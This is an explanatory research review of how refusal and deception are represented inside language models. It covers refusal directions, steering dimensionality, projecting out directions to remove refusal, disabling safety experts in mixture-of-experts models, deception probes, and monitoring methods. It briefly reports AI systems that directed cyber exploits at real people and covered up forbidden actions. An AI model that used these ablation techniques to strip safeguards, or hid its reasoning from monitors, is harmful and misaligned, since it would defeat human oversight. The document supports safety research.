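r = (mean of x over harmful requests) − (mean of x over harmless requests)

The token is usually near the end of the prompt, where the model has read the whole request and is about to reply. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the harmful average is (5, 1) and the harmless average is (2, 1). Subtracting gives r = (3, 0). Averaging tends to cancel whatever varies from request to request, such as the topic. But like a probe, this method can pick up an accidental difference between the two sets, such as the length of the requests.

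Researchers then use r in two ways. To add the direction, they compute

x′ = x + αr

where α sets the strength. With α = 1, a typical harmless request moves from (2, 1) to (5, 1), the position of a typical harmful one. If the model now refuses to give a soup recipe, the direction is sufficient for refusal. To project the direction out, they compute

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r rescaled to length 1. This sets the component along r to zero and leaves everything else alone, so (5, 1) becomes (0, 1). If the model now answers requests it used to refuse, it needed that component in order to refuse them.

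Steering along an average difference between two sets of activations works better when the individual differences point in similar directions and the two sets are well separated, as Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025). *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that simple measures of separation correlate with steering success across model families. Refusal is a favorable case on both counts, because developers train models to treat harmful and harmless requests very differently. A single direction might work much less well for a behavior that developers did not train so deliberately.

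### Thirteen models, one direction each

The view goes back to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction that made the model refuse harmless requests when added and stop refusing most harmful ones when projected out. The direction differed between models, so the claim is only that the search succeeds at every size.

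Projecting out the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability, except TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) repeated this test on seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, and scores fell by 3.0 to 8.3 percentage points. A direction they found by a different method reduced the drop by about 40% on average. The difference in means therefore seems to pick up something besides refusal.

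Arditi and colleagues found a weaker effect in Llama 2 models that ran with their default system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. They also cautioned that the finding might not hold in larger models, and said they didn't know what the direction meant.

Later work has revised two parts of this picture. The first is the choice of zero. In the toy example, a typical harmless request has a value of 2 along r, so projecting the direction out overshoots and leaves the stream somewhere it would not normally be. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, kept the single direction but proposed moving the component to its harmless average instead of to zero, which takes (5, 1) to (2, 1). ("Affine" means linear plus a constant, and the harmless average supplies the constant.) They tested the method on ten models, including Llama 3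 70B. In one recurrent network, which is not a transformer, ordinary projection produced gibberish while the corrected version produced coherent text.

The other revision splits the direction in two. *Minionese* (2026) summarizes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and another for refusal at the tokens after it. A jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around safety training, can suppress the refusal direction while the model still represents the request as harmful. A developer who wants to detect dangerous requests should therefore probably monitor the harmfulness direction.

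### Steering dimensionality

"One direction is enough" is a vague claim until someone says enough for what. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, propose a definition. Let S(k) be the share of replies in which steering with k directions has the intended effect and the text stays coherent. A behavior has steering dimensionality t if

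S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t

for both adding and projecting out. In words, control improves up to t directions and then levels off. If success were 55% with one direction, 75% with two, 94% with three and 95% with five, the dimensionality would be three. The coherence requirement matters because a model that produces nonsense has technically stopped refusing, and an experimenter could otherwise score well by breaking it.

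Wang and colleagues tested two kinds of refusal in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first comes from safety training, as when a model declines to write a message bullying a child. The second comes from an instruction to refuse everything, as when a model declines to compare nuclear fission with fusion. For each kind, they collected 200 contrasting pairs and used three standard methods to extract subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions.

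Refusal from safety training needed one dimension in both models. A single direction was nearly as good as five at inducing refusal, and projecting out one was enough to suppress it. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. The exception was principal component analysis on the Llama model. This makes sense because that method subtracts the average difference before finding the main axes, and Arditi and colleagues used the average difference as their direction.

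Five dimensions did not capture refusal on instruction. In the Llama model, success at inducing refusal mostly leveled off at three directions with one method, but projecting the subspace out did little to suppress refusal. In the Qwen model, projecting it out changed the behavior but also damaged the text. Subspaces taken from safety refusal also did little to suppress refusal on instruction, so the two kinds of refusal look different inside the model even when the replies read almost the same.

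The researchers built the pairs differently for the two kinds of refusal, which complicates the comparison. For safety refusal, they compared harmful and harmless requests before the model had replied. For refusal on instruction, they compared finished replies, one refusing and one helpful, and read the activations at the end. A direction that separates finished replies may describe the text already written instead of the decision to write it. The failure of five dimensions could therefore mean that refusal on instruction is complex, or that these were the wrong five.

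*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) gives some independent evidence that context matters. It compares refusals of harmful requests with over-refusals, in which a model turns down an innocent request that looks dangerous. Accounting for 80% of the variance in activations took substantially more components for over-refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. Variance is only indirect evidence about control, because activations can vary a great deal in ways that don't affect what the model does.

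### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger and colleagues make the main objection to the single-direction account. They used gradient descent, rather than averaging activations, to search for any vector with three properties: adding more of it steadily increases refusal, projecting it out stops refusal, and projecting it out barely changes replies to harmless requests.

They then searched for whole regions of such vectors. A refusal cone with N dimensions is the set of all combinations

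r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ ≥ 0 and not all zero

where the b's are perpendicular to one another and every direction in the set controls refusal. In two dimensions this is a quarter of the plane. The λ's can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction would work against refusal. The researchers sampled 256 directions from each cone to check that they worked, and reported cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested. The worst directions in a cone did get worse as the number of dimensions rose. In Gemma 2 2B the benefit of extra dimensions stopped at four.

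A cone doesn't by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms. Two perpendicular directions can still depend on each other, because removing one in an early layer changes what later layers compute. When Wollschläger and colleagues projected out a direction perpendicular to the difference in means, the difference-in-means direction became weaker in later layers, and the reverse was also true. They therefore set a stricter standard, representational independence, under which removing either direction must not change the other's strength at any layer they check.

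Several directions came close to meeting this standard and still influenced refusal, although each new one had a weaker effect than those before it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing them together had a larger effect than removing them one at a time, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means vectors from different layers brought no such gain. This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism in that model, which has only about 2 billion parameters. The researchers acknowledge that they trained all the directions toward the same target replies, so the search may have missed more distinct mechanisms.

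### How one direction can be enough when many exist

Both claims can be true of the same model, although they sound contradictory. Suppose a stream has two coordinates and the model refuses whenever their sum is above 4. A harmful request is at (3, 3), with a sum of 6, and a harmless one is at (1, 1), with a sum of 2.

| Direction | Harmful request after projecting it out | Sum | Harmless request after adding 3 units | Sum |
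|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 3) | 3 | (4, 1) | 5 |
| (0, 1) | (3, 0) | 3 | (1, 4) | 5 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 0) | 0 | (3.1, 3.1) | 6.2 |

All three directions pass both tests, and so does every direction between the two axes. Wollschläger and colleagues would find a two-dimensional cone in this model. Wang and colleagues would find a steering dimensionality of one, because a single direction already stops the refusal and a second adds no further effect. Both would be right, since the model has one mechanism, a threshold on a sum, and infinitely many directions that affect it.

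The example also shows why a direction that works may not be the one the model "uses". Moving along (1, −1) leaves the sum unchanged, so the vectors (3, 0) and (5, −2) have the same effect on refusal. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) prove more generally that if some changes to the activations don't affect the output, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent, at least for changes small enough that the model responds roughly linearly. They also tested five traits other than refusal, such as formality and truthfulness, in two small models, and found that adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector made little difference. In one comparison, two vectors more than 120 degrees apart had about the same effect on sentiment. They take this as support for their theory, but it could also mean that neither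 vector had much effect.

A second version of the toy model has two mechanisms. It refuses if the first coordinate is above 2, which happens with dangerous requests, or if the second is above 2, which happens with questions it can't answer. A dangerous request sits at (3, 0) and an unanswerable one at (0, 3). Adding enough of either coordinate causes refusal. Projecting out the first coordinate stops only the refusal of dangerous requests. But projecting out the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) moves the two requests to (1.5, −1.5) and (−1.5, 1.5). Neither point crosses a threshold, so the model refuses neither request. Removing this one direction disables both mechanisms, so stopping refusals by removing one direction doesn't show that there is only one mechanism.

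Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found something close to this in three real models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They estimated a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of crime-related requests, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees. Adding nearly any of the directions made the models refuse almost everything, including harmless requests. The refusals differed mainly in style. For example, adding the direction for requests that treat the model as human produced replies stressing that the model isn't human.

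Projecting the directions out gave a less uniform result. In Gemma 2 9B, removing any single category's direction stopped at most 14.1% of the refusals in a mixed test set, while removing a direction estimated from all 11 categories together stopped 81.1%. The categories differed far more in the Qwen model, where removing one direction stopped 73.5% of the refusals and removing another stopped only 0.9%. Joad and colleagues also examined SAE features in the Gemma model and a Llama model, and found a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus others tied to a particular style or subject. Each direction is largely a different mixture of the shared core, which explains how such different directions can have the same overall effect. The finding also suggests that a single direction is a good unit for controlling refusal but a poor one for explaining why a model refused.

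### What the view predicts for larger models

On the single-direction view, the number of neurons involved in refusal can grow from thousands to millions while the number of directions needed to control it stays at or near one. The results at 70 and 72 billion parameters from Arditi and colleagues and from Marshall and colleagues fit this view. Some researchers expect single directions to work even better as models improve. Daniel Beaglehole, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues observed that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable," according to UC San Diego's article *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements*. One plausible reason is that more capable models separate concepts more cleanly, since a mean difference works best when concepts are well separated.

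Other results point the opposite way. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, added a refusal vector to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and measured how often they chose a refusing answer over a complying one. The effect shrank with size, following the fitted curve

y = 0.081 + 2.4 e^(−0.42x)

where x is billions of parameters and y is the peak effect. This gives about 0.21 at 7 billion, 0.09 at 13 billion and 0.08 at 70 billion, so nearly all the decline comes between the two smaller models. A curve with three adjustable constants can pass through almost any three falling points, and it says little about larger models. A weaker effect also doesn't mean that a model needs more directions. It may only need a stronger push along the same one.

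The cones are a more direct challenge because they concern the number of directions. In Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger models supported cones of higher dimension. They suggest that a wider residual stream, 5,120 coordinates against 1,536, has room for more of these directions. If width is the cause, cone dimension should grow slowly with model size, since Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have streams of the same width. Finding more directions that work also doesn't mean that more are needed, as the toy example shows. Evidence that one direction is no longer enough would count against the view much more clearly, and *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports this for Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or more.

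The number of directions that control refusal may depend more on training than on model size. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a one-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model and traced its low-dimensional refusal to the repetitive openings of the refusals in its training data. If most refusals begin with nearly the same words, training pushes the activations in nearly the same direction each time. Labunets measured the spread with stable rank, the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared one. Singular values of 3, 1 and 1 give 11/9, about 1.2, so one direction dominates, while three equal values give 3. Training on more varied openings could raise the stable rank and make refusal harder to remove by projecting out a vector. If so, a large model trained on formulaic refusals could depend on one direction while a small model trained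 on varied refusals depends on several.

Separating these explanations would require measuring steering dimensionality in models of different sizes with the same refusal training. Wang and colleagues tested only two models, from different families, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and they say the result needs checking at other scales. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and showed that a single direction has a large effect in big models. They tested one direction at a time, so their results don't show whether a second or third would add to that effect.

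## The case that safety structure spreads out as models grow

Most of the experiments on neurons and directions used models with fewer than 40 billion parameters. If refusal works differently in much larger models, these results could mislead the people who build and monitor those larger models. The boldest claim of this kind comes from dealignai's web report. *Safety Across Scale* argues that safety mechanisms pass through distinct phases between 0.8 and 397 billion parameters, from a removable circuit to something inseparable from the ability to reason. Its published evidence is thin, because eight of the nine models belong to one family, Qwen 3.5, and the tests cover only 19 categories of prompt. The ninth model, with 172 billion parameters, doesn't fit the pattern, though that result rests on three test cases.

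A better argument combines several effects. Larger models have room for backup copies of a safety mechanism, and their other parts may compensate if a copy is removed. A model that reasons before answering can reach the same refusal by more than one route. Mixture-of-experts designs add experts and routing decisions as possible units of analysis. If these effects combine, removing a few parts would disable refusal in a small model but do little in a large one, where removing enough parts to weaken refusal would also damage the model's other abilities.

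### Backup copies

Training could unintentionally produce backup safety mechanisms. A model might learn to refuse weapons requests from one set of examples and to refuse fraud requests from another, and end up with two mechanisms that each respond to most harmful requests.

Backups also get harder to find as models grow. To detect a mechanism with a single backup, a researcher would have to remove heads in pairs. Qwen3-8B has about 660,000 pairs, while Qwen3-32B has about 8.4 million. A researcher could therefore find fewer critical heads in the larger model only because the search was less complete.

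However, a large model may have room for backups without developing them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) reports that safety in current models depends too heavily on a small set of attention heads, and proposes a training method to spread it over more of them. Such a method would be unnecessary if ordinary training reliably produced backups.

### Compensation after damage

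*The Hydra Effect* (2023) provides more direct evidence for compensation. When researchers removed one attention layer of a language model, another layer changed its output in a way that made up for part of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a model during training and would have encouraged this kind of compensation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads with the formula

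self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

The direct effect is how much the head's own output raises the score of the correct next token. If a head contributes 0.5 but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families and sizes, but it was partial and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcorrected and did better without the head.

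None of this shows that compensation grows with scale, and in the most direct test it shrank. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied six Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same text in the same order. The models had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". The researchers removed the attention heads that retrieve the name until the lost direct contribution came to 0.5 logits (the units of a model's raw scores). The rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits in the smallest model, slightly more than the loss, but only about 0.12 in the largest.

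Much of the difference came from heads that work against the correct answer by lowering the score of a name the model is about to repeat. These heads suppress it less when the retrieval signal weakens. They remove about 25% of the correct name's lead in the smallest model but only about 5% in the largest, so the largest model has much less suppression to lose.

Other heads also responded, and their number grew with model size. In the 1-billion-parameter model, one head accounted for 90% of the helpful response, while in the 12-billion-parameter model it took 34 heads to reach that share. Preventing those 34 heads from adjusting increased the damage by another 0.30 logits, so their response helped. The larger model's compensation was more spread out but less effective overall. This supports the idea that structure spreads with size, but counts against the idea that larger models are harder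 to damage. However, the task is much simpler than refusal, and a 12-billion-parameter model is still small.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether compensation is a response to damage at all. They gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters true and false statements to judge, and weakened the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They then measured how much each of 81 later units contributed to the correct verdict, and fitted

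E(λ) = own + γλ

where λ is the strength of the original signal: 1 is normal, 0 means that the neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 reverses the signal. The slope γ is fixed for each unit. Suppose own is 1 and γ is −3. The unit contributes −2 in normal operation and +1 when the signal is gone. An experimenter would see it apparently come to the rescue, although it followed the same rule throughout.

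Of the 81 units, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were negative. Ahmad and colleagues could partly predict the size of the slope from the weights alone. The relaxing heads in the Pythia models look like the same phenomenon. If most compensation works this way, researchers could estimate it before removing anything, and compensation would be less of an obstacle to finding the right unit in a large model. But Ahmad and colleagues didn't compare models of different sizes.

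### Reasoning as another route to refusal

A chat model without a reasoning mode has to start its reply immediately, so its decision to refuse comes at the end of the prompt. A reasoning model can decide later. It can also write in its reasoning that a request violates a policy, and that conclusion can then affect the reply through the text as well as through the activations.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much written reasoning affects compliance in four models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. For each of 1,946 prompts, they generated five chains of thought and then five replies from each chain. In all four models, compliance varied much less among replies from the same chain than among replies from different chains. This difference would not appear if compliance were determined before the reasoning began. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B,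 replies from the same chain had an average standard deviation of only 0.003 on a compliance scale from 0 to 1.

On prompts where the reasoning determined the outcome, a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often committed to complying or refusing in the first sentence of its reasoning. For one harmful request, two openings with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety policies, reached its decision more gradually. For these prompts, a sentence of the chain of thought may be a more useful unit of analysis than anything inside a single layer.

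Yamaguchi and colleagues also projected out a refusal direction, as Arditi and colleagues had done in ordinary chat models. Harmful compliance rose in all four reasoning models, but less reliably than in the earlier work, and performance on reasoning tests typically fell by 5 to 30%. This fits the prediction that refusal becomes harder to separate from general ability, but not the claim that size is responsible, because the models are no larger than many of those in which the original method worked well. Developers tend to give their largest models the most reasoning training, so anyone surveying public models could easily mistake the effect of that training for an effect of size. Running the Qwen3 models with reasoning on and then off would be a cleaner test.

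### Experts and routing as units

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router gives every expert a weight, and the layer's output is a weighted sum:

output = Σ pₑ FFNₑ(x)

where FFNₑ is expert e's feed-forward network, pₑ is its weight, and the sum covers only the chosen experts. A researcher could look for safety in an expert or in the pattern of routing.

*SAFEx* (2025) looks for safety structure in the experts of mixture-of-experts models. It identifies experts that are especially active on plainly worded harmful requests but not on versions disguised to get past safety training, then measures refusals with those experts disabled.

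| Model | Total parameters | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5B | 12 of 6,144 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 14.3B | 5 of 1,440 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 16.4B | 5 of 1,728 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 46.7B | 2 of 256 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

(The totals leave out shared experts.)

A drop of about 20 points is large for so few experts. It depended on more than how heavily the experts were used, since a cruder way of choosing 15 experts in Qwen3 lowered refusals by only 7 points. However, all four models still refused most of the requests, so these experts can't be the whole mechanism.

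The table doesn't support the idea that safety spreads over more experts as the parameter count rises. Mixtral is the largest model and needed the fewest experts disabled. Its experts are also much bigger. Dividing total parameters by the number of experts gives an upper limit of about 180 million parameters per expert in Mixtral and 5 million in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The 12 Qwen3 experts therefore contain far fewer parameters than the two Mixtral experts, so counting only experts would give the opposite ranking.

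In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that the safety of a mixture-of-experts model depends on routing, meaning which experts process a request. They found that further training changes the routing of harmful requests, even when the new examples are harmless, and that larger changes go with less safe replies. Their defense penalizes differences between the new and original routing weights on harmful requests. In OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, training on a mixture that included harmful examples raised the share of unsafe replies from 0 to 62% without the defense and to 5% with it.

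The tests covered eight models, including a Mixtral model with 141 billion parameters, where the defense cut unsafe replies from 78% to 8%. Routing was therefore a useful unit for protecting safety at both ends of a 20-fold range of sizes. The result doesn't prove that particular experts produce the refusals, because keeping the routing steady may also preserve other parts of the model's original behavior.

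*Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) suggests that the expert is a less fundamental unit. The researchers steered three models against refusal, using a direction from either the whole residual stream or a single expert's output. The residual-stream direction worked well despite the models' complicated routing. A single expert's direction had 78% of that effect on average when the researchers could choose the best location, but only 54% at the location where the residual-stream direction worked best. Even at 78%, the expert may only be passing on a refusal signal that earlier layers computed, since every expert takes the residual stream as input.

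How often the router chose an expert for harmful requests was also a poor predictor of how well that expert's direction worked, except in GPT-OSS-20B. The gap between experts and the whole stream widened when the system prompt included safety instructions. Marbut and colleagues suggest that experts may hold refusal behavior learned in training, while attention carries refusals that depend on instructions. They didn't isolate attention to test this.

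Researchers also disagree about whether an expert has one recognizable job. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues for the whole expert as the unit of analysis, because its neurons are less polysemantic than those of ordinary models and the router limits its inputs. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) cites evidence that one expert can serve several subject areas and that routing may depend on the token's identity instead of its subject. As with the neurons that inneratom-ai examined, some of the apparent specialization may come from the router. Developers also build small models with experts, such as OLMoE, so the appearance of experts as units is not itself an effect of scale.

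### Counting deception directions by size

The most direct evidence that a safety-related property spreads out with size comes from a study of deception. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes on six models. Four were Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and two were versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. They reduced multiple-choice questions from MMLU to two options each and asked the model to argue persuasively for one option. An argument counted as deceptive if it supported the wrong answer.

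The probe was a logistic regression, a classifier that draws one flat boundary through activation space, applied to the residual stream at the argument's last token. Probes did no better than chance on the 1.5-billion-parameter models. The best probe accuracy was roughly 70 to 80% on the ordinary 7B and 14B models, and above 90% on the 7B reasoning model. Accuracy usually peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

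To count directions, the researchers used iterative null-space projection, which repeats a simple cycle:

1. Train a linear probe to separate deceptive from honest arguments, and call its direction w.
2. Project w out of every activation, so that this probe has nothing left to use.
3. Train a new probe on what remains, and project out its direction too.
4. Continue until a new probe can do no better than chance.

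After k rounds, the activations are

xₖ = Pₖ … P₂P₁x

where Pᵢ projects out the i-th probe's direction. The number of rounds before accuracy reaches chance serves as the number of deception directions. Boxo and colleagues found about 20 in the 3B model and nearly 100 in both the 14B model and the 7B reasoning model. They expect the number to keep growing as models become more capable.

### Why more directions need not mean more mechanisms

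The method can find many directions even when deception has only one. Suppose that deceptive and honest activations differ only along a direction u, and that the probe finds a direction whose cosine similarity with u is c. Projecting out the probe's direction leaves a fraction √(1 − c²) of the difference. If c is 0.8 in every round, each round leaves 60% of the remaining difference, and five rounds leave less than 8% of the total. If c is 0.3, each round leaves about 95%, and almost 40% of the total remains after 20 rounds. The method would therefore find a handful of directions in a model where c is 0.8 and dozens in a model where c is 0.3.

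A wider residual stream makes this more likely, because estimating a direction with more coordinates from the same number of examples usually produces a larger error. Boxo and colleagues call the stream's width a key factor in their probes' success. Width probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since the stream widens by a factor of 3.3 from the 1.5B model to the 14B one, while the number of directions grows almost fivefold over the narrower range from 3B to 14B. But the count also depends on how well the first probe does, because a probe that starts at 80% has further to fall than one that starts at 65%.

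The larger models were also better at the task. A checker classified 66.5% of the 1.5B model's replies as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the 14B model. The researchers filtered out arguments that didn't follow the instructions, but the larger models' remaining arguments may still have been clearer examples of deception, and so easier to detect. Counting directions for an unrelated property, such as whether a text is formal, in the same six models would be a useful control. If that number also rose fivefold, the increase would be weak evidence of a change specific to deception.

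Even a perfect count would show where information is available, not how many parts produce it. One neuron could produce a signal that a hundred later neurons each copy in a different direction. A probe placed after them would find many directions, but removing the first neuron would eliminate them all. To show that the mechanism had spread, researchers would need to remove candidate parts from models of several sizes and find that larger models required more removals for the same effect. The deception study didn't include such an experiment.

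If larger models encoded deception in a more complicated way, more flexible probes might do better than simple ones. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared seven types of probe in Mistral Small 3.1, with 24 billion parameters, and Gemma 2 27B. It scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that the probe rates a random deceptive reply above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four kinds of lie in the Mistral model, logistic regression averaged 0.47, a probe that also used interactions between coordinates averaged 0.42, and one that separated truth from the presence of words like "not" averaged 0.48. The interaction probe helped in some cases, such as when Gemma falsely denied having dangerous knowledge (0.54 against 0.35), but there was no consistent gain.

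These researchers also used null-space projection, after which detection often stayed close to its original level. On lies told to win a persuasion game, for example, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.82. They conclude that the signal is partly distributed, though the doubts about counting directions apply here too. They had no smaller models from the same families for comparison, so the result can't show that size caused the spread.

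The type of lie mattered much more than the type of probe. The same logistic regression that scored 0.84 on the persuasion game scored 0.13 when Mistral denied having dangerous knowledge, so it consistently rated the honest replies as more deceptive. The information was available in the model, since probes trained and tested on the same kind of lie, using activations from a follow-up question about deception, averaged 0.93. But a direction learned from one kind of lie didn't carry over reliably to the others.

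## The case that the purpose and the behavior decide the unit

If the kind of lie can matter more than the kind of probe, researchers may do better to decide what the unit is for and which behavior it has to capture before looking for one that suits large models. On this view, no unit is right in general, and model size matters only if it changes the purpose or the behavior.

Sharkey and colleagues offer some support for choosing the unit by purpose. They argue that networks don't naturally divide into neurons, attention heads or layers, and they treat monitoring a model, modifying it and predicting its behavior as separate goals. If the architecture doesn't determine the right division, researchers need another reason to choose one, and their goal is an obvious one.

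### Four purposes

Safety researchers mostly want a unit for one of four purposes: detecting a problem, changing a behavior, auditing a model for hidden behavior, or explaining a mechanism.

A detector has to work on new inputs, so prediction is the most important criterion. People don't need to understand the unit, and the model doesn't need to use the information. But accuracy has to be very high, because real problems are rare. Suppose 100 of a million replies are deceptive. A detector that catches 95 of them and wrongly flags 1% of the honest replies will raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 will be correct. The need for accuracy favors classifiers trained on many labeled examples, which Shone and Dunlap found usually detect harmful text better than neurons do.

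When the goal is to change a behavior, side effects matter most and readability matters much less. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026) reports that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether steering with it will work. The direction that best detects a behavior is often not the one that best changes it.

Auditors don't know what they are looking for, so they can't collect labeled examples to train a probe. They need units that people can interpret. They can tolerate some mistakes, because they can check a promising lead in other ways.

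An explanation of a mechanism should use few units, each needed to explain the behavior, but the units can be of different kinds. For example, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers and added a statement that the user meant to do harm with the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 48.1%, roughly chance. Harm-detection features in the keys interacted with a refusal feature in the query and lowered the attention scores on the correct option, so the heads that normally find that option no longer did. Steering against that one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Explaining the drop requires both features and heads, because the features changed how the heads behaved, and that change affected the answer.

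The remaining criterion, recurrence in other models, isn't the most important one for any of these purposes. It matters mostly because it saves developers work when they can reuse last year's tools on this year's model.

### Why Anthropic's team changed its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to pursue a full account of how models work by breaking them into readable components and describing how the components interact. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team now favors research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and work that describes models "at different levels of abstraction". It concentrates on catching misaligned behavior that a model doesn't put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behavior, and it also does some basic science.

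One reason Lindsey gives is that developers can learn less from a model's written reasoning than they used to. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another is that AI systems, including Claude, have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of such incidents want to know what the model represented when it acted and what in the context led to the action, but they don't necessarily need a full list of the components involved.

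Gurnee and colleagues studied models at another level in their workspace research. They found that a model keeps a privileged set of representations that it can report on and reason with, alongside much more automatic processing. This divides the model by what it can do with information. A concept in the workspace could involve many neurons, and an investigator might be able to use it without knowing which ones.

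Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, from reverse-engineering networks to working directly on safety problems. Smith calls this approach pragmatic interpretability in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now measures its progress on test tasks, such as finding the hidden goal of a deliberately altered model.

The change of course by two leading teams is good evidence about what practitioners find useful. It is much weaker evidence about how networks are organized, since a complete decomposition could exist and still take too long to find. It also doesn't show that size is irrelevant. Lindsey is concerned about monitoring because models have become more capable, and the DeepMind team listed large models among the conditions in which existing techniques struggle.

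### Describing a whole activation in words

An auditor might prefer to read a description of everything in an activation instead of choosing between neurons, directions and features. SAEs don't provide such a description. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that someone still has to interpret their output.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that writes such descriptions. It uses two networks, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a residual-stream activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor, which has only the earlier layers of the model, reads those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. The researchers train the pair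 to minimize

L = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for texts that lead to a close reconstruction, while the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression.

They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares L with the error from guessing the average activation every time:

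FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error is 0.15, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense, so the two networks could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They also added a penalty to keep the descriptions readable. To check for a hidden code, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

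The descriptions are often wrong about details. For example, the verbalizer's description of a passage about Korean historical records included a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across several neighboring tokens were more likely to be true. This rate of false claims would be unacceptable in an automatic detector but is acceptable to an auditor looking for leads.

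One such lead came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language. They probably couldn't have trained a probe for this in advance.

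### What the descriptions found in audits

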